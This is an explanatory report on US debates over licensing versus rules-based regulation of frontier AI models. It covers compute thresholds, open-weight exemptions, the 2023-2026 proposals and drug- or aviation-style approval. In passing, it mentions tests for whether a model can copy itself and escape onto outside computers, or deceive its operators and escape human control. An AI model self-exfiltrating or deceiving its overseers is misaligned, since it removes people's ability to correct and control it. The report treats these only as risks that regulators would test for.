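# Licensing or Rules for Frontier AI Models, and Exemptions for Open-Weight Developers

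## Licenses, rules without licenses, and open weights

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Governments worry that people could use them to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers, and that developers could lose control of them. A government can require developers to get permission before they train or release a model. Alternatively, it can let them proceed without permission but impose duties, such as testing the model and reporting accidents, and punish developers who neglect them. Washington is still debating this choice. The executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, the order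 explicitly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

Under either approach, lawmakers have to decide how to treat developers who publish their models for anyone to download. They often exempt these developers, in whole or in part. The effect of an exemption depends on which requirements it removes, so this section describes the kinds of regulation first.

### What makes something a license

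Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, define a regulatory license as authorization to do what the law otherwise prohibits. A software license instead sets the terms on which a developer lets other people use its model, and does not require government involvement. Arguments about open models often refer to both kinds in the same paragraph.

A regulatory license is distinguished by its default, meaning whether an activity is allowed before an agency acts. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of government permits of every sort, places permits on a line between two extremes. At one end, an activity is "prohibited until permitted", so the applicant must file papers and wait for the agency to examine and approve that particular case. At the other end, the activity is "permitted until prohibited", so anyone who fits a published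 description may go ahead, and the agency steps in only if it finds a reason to. Biber and Ruhl count both as permits, but in the debate over AI, "license" usually means the first. Rules-based regulation, as people contrast it with licensing, requires no permit. Duties bind the developer from the start, and an authority enforces them through inspections, orders, fines or lawsuits.

Licenses and rules without licenses differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. If an understaffed agency never responds, a developer that needs a license cannot release its model, but one subject only to rules can release it on schedule.

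A legal requirement can function as a license even if the statute calls it something else. Guha and colleagues give the example of pesticides, which US law requires manufacturers to "register" with the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a registration. The federal Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies act, includes both "registration" and "statutory exemption" in its definition of a license.

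### The steps from disclosure to license

Several steps lie between no regulation and a license. Each can stand alone, though lawmakers often combine them.

| Step | What it demands of the developer | Can the developer release without the authority's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or hand over set information about the model, such as test results | Yes |
| Notification | Tell an authority about a particular model | Yes |
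| Waiting period | Hold the release for a fixed time while an authority may examine the model | Yes, once the time has run out |
| Stop order | Halt, restrict or withdraw the model if an authority orders it | Yes, until an order arrives |
| License | Apply, and hold the release until an authority approves | No |

Older fields of regulation offer examples of such combinations. Biber and Ruhl describe "notice-of-intent" systems, which combine notification with a possible stop order. A company tells the agency what it is about to do and may proceed unless the agency moves to halt it. US merger law combines notification with a waiting period. Companies planning a large deal file papers and then usually wait 30 days, and if the government still objects, it has to go to court.

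*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry for AI models that Hadfield first proposed in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country. They would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into each model, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. But the government could still halt a model's deployment quickly by suspending its registration, because commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

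In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) attributes support for licensing to a fear that some harms would be too severe to leave to liability, which applies only after the damage is done. He shows that a license could cover the computing cluster, the training run, the deployment of the finished model, or all three. In his illustration, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. He argues that regulating deployment alone is not enough, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before anyone had applied to deploy it.

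Writing about permits in other industries, Biber and Ruhl argue that case-by-case permission is worthwhile when an activity can do serious harm and reviewing each case closely can reduce that harm. A general permission works better when the stakes of each case are small. They add that much of the cost of getting a permit is fixed, so it burdens small applicants most and favors companies that have been through the process before.

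Guha and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a close look would achieve as much with AI. A car can go through a crash test that mimics real accidents, but a general-purpose model has no particular job, so an examiner has no obvious equivalent test. Developers also update their models frequently, and the authority would have to decide which updates need a new license. These are strong objections to a license that certifies a model as safe in general. They have less force against a narrower license that depends on, for example, whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, because the examiner at least knows what to look for.

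### Specific rules and broad principles

"Rules-based" also has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, use it to describe how specific a requirement is. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For frontier AI, a rule might require developers to evaluate every model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, whereas a principle might state only that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".

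The trade-offs between specific rules and principles are familiar from other industries. With specific rules, companies know what is required of them, and inspectors can check compliance cheaply. But rules go out of date, and they encourage box-ticking or even evasion, such as Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, which Schuett and colleagues cite. Principles last longer, and officials can write them before anyone knows what good practice looks like. But they cost more to enforce and leave companies unsure how to comply.

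Schuett and colleagues treat principles and specific rules as ends of a spectrum. For frontier AI, they recommend starting near the principles end, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply, and moving toward specific rules as good practice emerges. Their advice depends on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that companies know more than regulators, and that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. A reader who rejects those assumptions should want more rules sooner.

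By contrast, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that most proposals for governing frontier AI stay at the level of principle, and that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text. This criticism applies more to policy proposals than to statutes, but a legislator who has to write a bill will recognize the problem.

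Whether developers need a license is a separate question from how detailed the rules should be. Schuett and colleagues list licenses and compulsory insurance among the enforcement tools that work in advance, but take no position on which tools are best. Drivers need a license and must also obey specific rules such as speed limits. US nuclear reactors need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, yet from the 1990s the commission moved away from detailed rules and toward principles. The detailed rules had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, and critics thought them too burdensome.

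The choices affect each other, though. A developer can tolerate a vague duty if it may act on its own interpretation and defend it later, but if it needs a license first, an official interprets the duty and decides whether the model can be released.

### How a law picks its models

Whichever approach lawmakers take, they have to say which models and which developers they mean. The most popular yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A standard approximation gives the figure:

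training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four go into calculating how to adjust the parameters.

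Llama 3.1 405B, for example, which Meta released for download in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the next administration rescinded. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, a common design now, only the active parameters count in this formula.

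Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, weighs that advantage against the fact that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models with less compute than the threshold. US export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by its operations per second, and officials kept raising the number as ordinary machines caught up, until the measure became useless. Schuett and colleagues accept compute only as a first filter to decide which developers must carry out a thorough risk assessment.

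Capability tests come closer to measuring the real concern. The June 2026 executive order sets a classified threshold for a model's skill at cyber operations. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a threshold based on measured capability can govern release and is of little use for governing training. Good tests are also hard to design.

Other criteria are based on money or on the developer. A 2023 Senate bill from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required "dominant" generative AI platforms, defined by monthly users and annual sales, to hold a license. A test like this spares small companies and university laboratories, but it doesn't measure what a model can do, and a small company can release a dangerous model.

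The wording of a threshold matters as much as what it measures. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. That wording would have covered more models as training became more efficient. The final version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so more models would have fallen outside it as computing got cheaper.

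Hadfield and her co-authors defined the frontier differently. They suggested setting their registry's threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge ended there. They did not claim that danger began at that point. On this view, a model could leave the category once officials understood it.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A model's parameters are also called its weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a service, such as a website or an interface for other companies' software. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run.

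Open source is a stricter term, though people disagree about how strict. They generally agree that anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, though not always the data themselves. Many models that the press calls open source don't meet this definition. Hadfield notes that developers of "open" models, including Meta with its Llama family, often keep their methods and data sources hidden. Meta's software license for Llama 3.1 also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Llama 3.1 is therefore an open-weight model but not an open-source one by the Initiative's definition. Depending on how drafters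 define the term, an exemption for "open-source" models can be much narrower than an exemption for open weights, or just as wide.

For a regulator, one of the most important facts about published weights is that nobody can recall them. The developer can delete its own copy from the web, but copies that others have already downloaded still work. A stop order against a closed model can take effect within hours, because the developer can switch off the service. The same order against an open-weight model works fully only if it arrives before the developer uploads the weights.

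Once a developer releases a model's weights, it no longer sees or controls what people do with the model. They run it on their own machines and can retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. Smith suggests that a license could oblige developers to monitor what goes into and comes out of a deployed model. That is an ordinary condition for a closed model, but a publisher of open weights could not meet it for copies running elsewhere. Hadfield's off-switch has a similar difficulty, since it relies on buyers checking a model's registration, possibly each time they use it. She leaves open whether the check should extend to a business that uses a model only internally.

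A duty that applies before release can cover both open-weight and closed models, but much of what a regulator might do after release works only on closed ones. This is why exemptions matter. Biber and Ruhl describe a full exemption as a safe harbor, meaning that the agency cannot single out a qualifying project and regulate it. If open-weight models have such an exemption, an agency that learns of a dangerous one before its release may have no legal power to intervene, and after the release it has little practical power either. Whether that is a serious loss depends on the evidence about the harms and benefits of open release, which researchers dispute.

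Three questions therefore matter for any law or proposal on frontier models. The first is what, if anything, a developer must do before release, such as complete paperwork, wait or get approval. The second is who can stop a release, and whether that power still has any effect once the weights are public. The third is whether developers who publish weights have the same duties as other developers, lighter ones or none.

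## Proposals for a federal AI license, 2023 to 2025

Licensing became a serious proposal in Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier. Several senators said Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

At the hearing recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He then asked for safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before deployment. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results. This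 is a license in the strict sense, because a model that failed the tests could not be released.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted to license much more powerful systems, not the models of 2023, as the field moved toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that getting there might take a long time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define what it covers, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities and gave two impromptu examples: a model that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, and one that could help create new biological agents.

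He wanted startups, researchers and open-source developers to work under lighter rules if their models fell below the threshold. These weaker models would not have needed a license, whether open or closed. A developer who wanted to publish the weights of a model above the threshold would have needed one like anyone else.

The other witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported one and wanted a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before a product reached a hundred million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether developers should need a license, she said "some of them potentially, yes".

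### The white paper of July 2023

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller case for regulating frontier models. Its 24 authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a July 2023 paper, gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers can miss them. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Models also spread through open release, imitation or theft. When Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

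The paper mainly asked governments to help develop safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and find some way to make them comply with the standards. Licensing was one option for securing compliance, but the paper considered it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. The paper also warned that requiring licenses for the models of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

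If licensing became necessary, Anderljung and colleagues thought it could be required for deployment or for development. A deployment license would depend on showing that the model met safety standards. A development license could require, for example, good security against theft and a risk assessment before training began. Like Smith, they wanted to guard against theft before release. They added that companies use models internally long before selling them and may never sell some of them. Precedents include the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the United States need before test flights, and the requirement that laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens register with the government and accept inspections.

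The paper was more restrictive on open models than Altman had sounded. It called open release "an important public good", but suggested that developers hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that deployment was safe. It compared this to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to fix it.

### From a licensing framework to an evaluation bill

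Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify. In September 2023 they published a framework for legislation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarized its first pillar as a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. According to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*, the framework would let the body audit companies that applied for licenses and let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible.

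The framework went further than either Altman or the white paper. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes its scope as "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was already on the market, so the proposal covered current models. A model could need a license because of either its capability or its use, so even a small facial-recognition model far from the frontier could qualify. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

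On September 29, 2025, the two senators introduced a less demanding bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, would fall below the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

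The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation program. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and training details. The department would run classified tests, including attacks by teams as skilled as serious criminals or spies, and give each developer a formal report. The tests would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help a foreign adversary build weapons. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" also includes a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, which seems hard to test for in a laboratory.

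Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. The penalty would be at least $1 million per day of violation, with no upper limit in the text.

The bill explicitly covers open-weight releases. It defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Its definition of a developer also includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A startup that downloaded a large enough open-weight model, retrained it and sold the result would therefore have to join the program. This would be a heavy demand on a small company, but the bill has no exception based on size.

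On paper, the bill requires testing and disclosure to the government rather than a license, because it sets no pass mark. A developer could do badly on every test, receive an alarming report and still release the model. However, the bill does not define when a developer has finished participating. If the department decided that participation meant waiting for the final report, a slow review would block a release, and the bill sets no deadline for that report. *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about chemical-facility security, calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" and notes that it provides no new money, which makes slow reviews more likely.

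The fine also works differently for open weights. A company that deployed a closed model without taking part in the program could withdraw it. If the company had published the weights instead, joining the program late would presumably stop the daily fine, but others would still have the model.

The senators' bill postponed the licensing question. It would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommended "licensing requirements", and to update the plan every year. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *S. 2938*, LegisLetter's bill tracker entry, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day of introduction as the latest action.

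### The argument for a license

The first argument for licensing is that some harms can't be undone. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, punishing the developer afterwards won't reverse the deaths, and if the model's weights are public, the authorities can't take it out of circulation.

A developer has the model, the test results and the staff who built it, while an outside agency sees little. If the agency has to show that a model is dangerous before it can act, the developer benefits from withholding information. Under a license, the developer has to produce evidence of safety before it can release the model. Marcus described this at the hearing as "a safety case", in which the company explains why the benefits outweigh the harms and outside scientists check the reasoning.

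Anderljung and colleagues point out that users keep finding abilities in released models that even the developers had missed. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably. This is a reason to test models thoroughly, but it also means that an examiner acting in good faith can wrongly approve a model.

Then there is money. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

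0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A safeguard that costs $100 million and removes the risk is worth more than that to society but less to the company, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

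All of this supports acting before release, but a law could do that without requiring permission, by ordering developers to test their models and fining those who don't. The argument for requiring permission is that a fine for skipping a test also comes late. At the minimum rate in the Blumenthal-Hawley bill, a full year of violation would cost $365 million, which a large company racing its competitors might accept. A stop order after release could still work on a closed model but not on published weights, so the argument for permission is strongest for the open release of very capable models.

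### Enforcement when training gets cheaper

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could enforce a licensing scheme, because malicious developers would not apply. The government could look for them by requiring data centers to report customers who use a lot of computing power, but training keeps getting cheaper, so the requirement would have to cover smaller and smaller customers.

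They note, for example, that the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took 60 days to train on 384 graphics processors. That is about 553,000 processor-hours, or roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price they cite. They conclude that a license would "at most, buy a few years of time".

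A 44-fold drop in training cost over seven years means that the cost halves about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a faster spread, since other developers commonly match or beat a new result within one or two years. But those developers are often large companies, such as Google DeepMind, which built a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. An authority can easily find a company like that. A license fails when a developer that the authorities can't find or reach can afford the training run.

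Supporters of licensing can accept much of this and reply that a delay of a few years would still be useful. DNA-synthesis companies could use the time to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software companies could use it to fix flaws before attackers get an AI that finds them. This argument depends on whether anyone would use the time. Also, most of the developers a license has to cover are not hiding. Altman told the senators that few companies could make models at the frontier, and that the United States had power over the supply of advanced chips.

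Foreign developers pose a harder problem for a federal license. Senator Dick Durbin pointed out at the hearing that an American agency would have no authority over AI from abroad. Altman and Marcus both wanted an international body, and Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Without such a body, an American license would restrict the release of American weights while anyone could download a comparable foreign model.

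Falling costs also make a compute threshold harder to set. A fixed threshold covers more small developers over time, but raising it exempts models with the capabilities that justified the license. A threshold based on capabilities avoids this, which is a good reason for Altman's preference, but it brings back the problem of finding developers who can train such a model cheaply.

### Incumbents and capture

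Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, draws on that experience to oppose AI licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and he argues that these licenses came to protect the businesses that held them. Broadcasters received theirs on the understanding that they would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but over time the industry got those conditions weakened or removed. He expects an AI license to become a similar "golden ticket" for the largest developers.

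The comparison has a weakness that Wheeler partly acknowledges. Two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so every license the FCC grants excludes someone else. AI models don't compete for a scarce resource in this way, so an agency could license every developer that met its standard. Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that Wheeler cites as an example of good regulation, carried an FCC seal because it met a technical standard for radio signals. Many radio devices need FCC certification before they go on sale, and few people regard it as a privilege for toy makers. The objection still holds for the costs of applying and the influence that license holders gain over the rules.

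Wheeler also compares open models to pirate radio. One station that the FCC shut down consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC finds such stations by tracing their signals from vehicles. A downloaded model gives off no signal, so the comparison, if anything, understates how hard open models would be to police. Wheeler would keep the standards and the agency from Altman's plan and apply the standards to everyone who offers AI, large or small.

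Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentration for other reasons. If thousands of applications rely on the same model, one security flaw affects them all. If every employer uses it to screen applicants, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. A handful of companies would also decide what chatbots may say and could sway the opinions of very many people.

These costs are real, but how much a license would add to them is less clear. Training a frontier model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, which kept most companies out even without a license requirement. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the one about enforcement, since an unenforceable rule would do little to reduce competition. Both can be true only if honest competitors obey the rule and dangerous ones ignore it. That would be the worst result, and a license with a low threshold could well produce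 it.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates, came up at the hearing. Marcus warned of rules that looked like action but achieved nothing except to "keep out the little players". Blumenthal said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and that companies would "run circles" around an agency without scientific expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lobbying for licenses as capture already under way.

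Anderljung and colleagues suggested several protections against regulatory capture. Agencies should hire experts, rotate their staff, consult a wide range of groups, and make officials wait before taking jobs at companies they used to regulate. The government could also subsidize small applicants' costs. These protections are not specific to licensing, since companies can also capture an agency that only writes rules. But companies gain more by capturing an agency that decides who may release a model. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favored avoiding a single powerful regulator, and recommended that developers report accidents and that outside auditors check their claims under government oversight. Those measures would give the government more information about the models but would not by themselves stop a release.

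### What the advocates want now

Altman has changed his position. On May 8, 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of that hearing describes him and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. In 2023 he had wanted a licensing agency only for much more powerful models, which could reconcile the two statements, but in 2025 he objected to prior approval itself.

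OpenAI has since moved part of the way back. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes a national framework built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed the plan. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the plan from turning into a licensing regime.

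OpenAI's own practice has been closer to asking permission. It released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 after saying the government had given it a green light, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September Altman called the voluntary federal review of the next model, Astra, a "productive process".

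His reversal counts a little against the theory that OpenAI wanted licenses to shut out competitors, because a company with that plan would have had reason to stick to it. But by 2025 a new administration far less interested in AI safety rules had taken office, so he may simply have dropped a request that had no chance.

Among the leading developers, Anthropic is now closer to Altman's former position. Its June 2026 framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this system to aviation safety.

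The campaign group ControlAI asks for much more in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which calls for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and on certain dangerous capabilities, including hacking and automated AI research. Before running an AI at all, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and advanced AI development would need a license. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described reliable control of a powerful model's behavior as a largely unsolved technical problem. Unless that has changed, a strict demand for proof would in effect ban any model that might have the forbidden capabilities. Open-weight developers would face the same test as everyone else before they had any weights to publish.

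## Drug-style approval applied to AI models

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines, a comparison Gary Marcus had made at the Senate hearing three years earlier. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) recounts that the White House soon sounded less keen on the idea. The June order did not create an approval system of this kind.

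Between 1906 and 1962, US drug law moved in stages from stop orders to a waiting period and then to a license. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but only once they were on sale. In 1937 a drug company sold a liquid strep medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died (Salvador 2024, *Certified Safe*). The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to object. If the agency did nothing, the company could sell the drug. Congress did not require explicit approval, along with proof that the drug worked, until 1962.

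### Tests plus a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system approval regulation. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the FDA. They define it as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a step such as selling a product, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. President Biden's 2023 order doesn't meet this definition, because it made some developers report test results but gave officials no power to refuse a release because of them. A license that depends only on a fee and a form doesn't meet it either, because the regulator can refuse the license but doesn't require tests.

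The two powers strengthen each other. The FDA can insist on well-run trials because it can reject the drug, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the agency is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the agency because most of their future profit depends on drugs it has not yet reviewed. Carpenter and Ezell add that the system's main cost is the experiments, not the agency's decision. A faster agency would thus save companies less than one might expect.

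### Where AI fits badly

The FDA approves a molecule, which is the same in the trial as in the pharmacy, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model is less fixed, because developers can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or connect it to software that lets it carry out long tasks. Either can change how dangerous the model is, so drug-style approval also raises the problem of deciding which updates need a new license. If the weights are public, anyone can make such changes, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that people who deploy models made by others could test them as thoroughly as the original developer.

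A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone could steal a failed AI model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, therefore ask whether approval should begin before training.

Their next objection concerns uncertainty. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have decades of data on how often. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. A standard rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

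3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The results of a drug trial apply to later patients only if the patients in the trial resemble them. An examiner who asks a model 3,000 questions and gets no dangerous answer can't infer how often the model will give one in use, because an attacker will keep looking for a question that works. Nobody can estimate the probability of many AI risks, and nobody has yet thought of some of them. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety testing to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

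A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but someone could use an AI model to harm people who have never used it, in countries whose governments never approved it. International agreement therefore matters more for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging, because European countries once had looser standards than the United States and tightened them over time, rather than causing American standards to fall.

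Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. An AI regulator that allowed a model's release on the condition that the developer test it later might have the same problem.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they don't rule it out. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, including accident reporting modeled on the FDA's system for side effects. Regulators could also develop standard tests. The FDA often approves drugs based on stand-in measures, such as whether a tumor shrinks, because waiting to see how long patients live would take years. An AI regulator might similarly test whether a model helps novices with a difficult laboratory procedure, as a stand-in for whether it would help them make a pathogen.

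The paper acknowledges that the first serious accident under this gradual approach could be catastrophic. Of its objections to approval, the lack of statistics seems the hardest to overcome, because decades of data on AI accidents don't exist, whereas lawyers can write a workable definition of a new model.

### How "Certified Safe" would work

Salvador designed a detailed approval process for AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. His plan would create a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy. For most projects, the agency would appoint a board of its own senior officials and independent experts to decide whether the project could move from one stage to the next.

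| Stage | What the developer provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of compute it intends to use | Whether the process applies |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a timetable, forecasts of its abilities, and plans for safety and security | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results from unfinished versions, and a plan for the final tests | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must achieve |
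| Final testing | Test results, a written argument for safety, and full access to the model | Whether the developer may deploy the model, and on what conditions |
| After release | Reports of incidents, and notice of planned safety fixes | Whether to suspend or revoke approval |

Oversight during training would rely largely on forecasts. Developers can use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, to predict the model's scores at set points in training. If the scores fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its forecast and may need better security. If the model were already as good as any in the world a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause. Developers would have a reason to forecast accurately, since predicting too high would mean paying for security they didn't need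 and predicting too low would risk a delay.

While training continues, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for the finished model. Aviation requirements are very exact. A two-engine airliner, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent after reaching 400 feet on takeoff. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because of its unusual features. Salvador specifies the approval procedure for AI but does not offer an equivalent list of requirements. He counts the difficulty of writing one among five "deep" challenges that need much more work before approval could succeed. Another is that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally.

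Open-weight models would get no exemption. A developer would have to say in advance how it planned to release a model, and the requirements would depend on that plan. Salvador suggests that when a developer plans to publish the weights, testers should consider fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous abilities, because people who download it could do the same. A safeguard that is easy to train away would then do little to help the model get approved. Approval could also come with conditions that only a closed service can meet, such as outside monitoring or a shutdown procedure, so an open release would be harder to approve.

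### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Salvador chose aviation partly for its safety record, which when he wrote was only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. In January 2025 a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people. That accident involved air traffic, not the airliner's design, so the Boeing 737 MAX is a more relevant failure. Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement and hid what it knew about an unsafe system. Two crashes killed 346 people, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a fraud charge. An AI regulator would rely on what developers told it at least as heavily as the FAA relied on Boeing.

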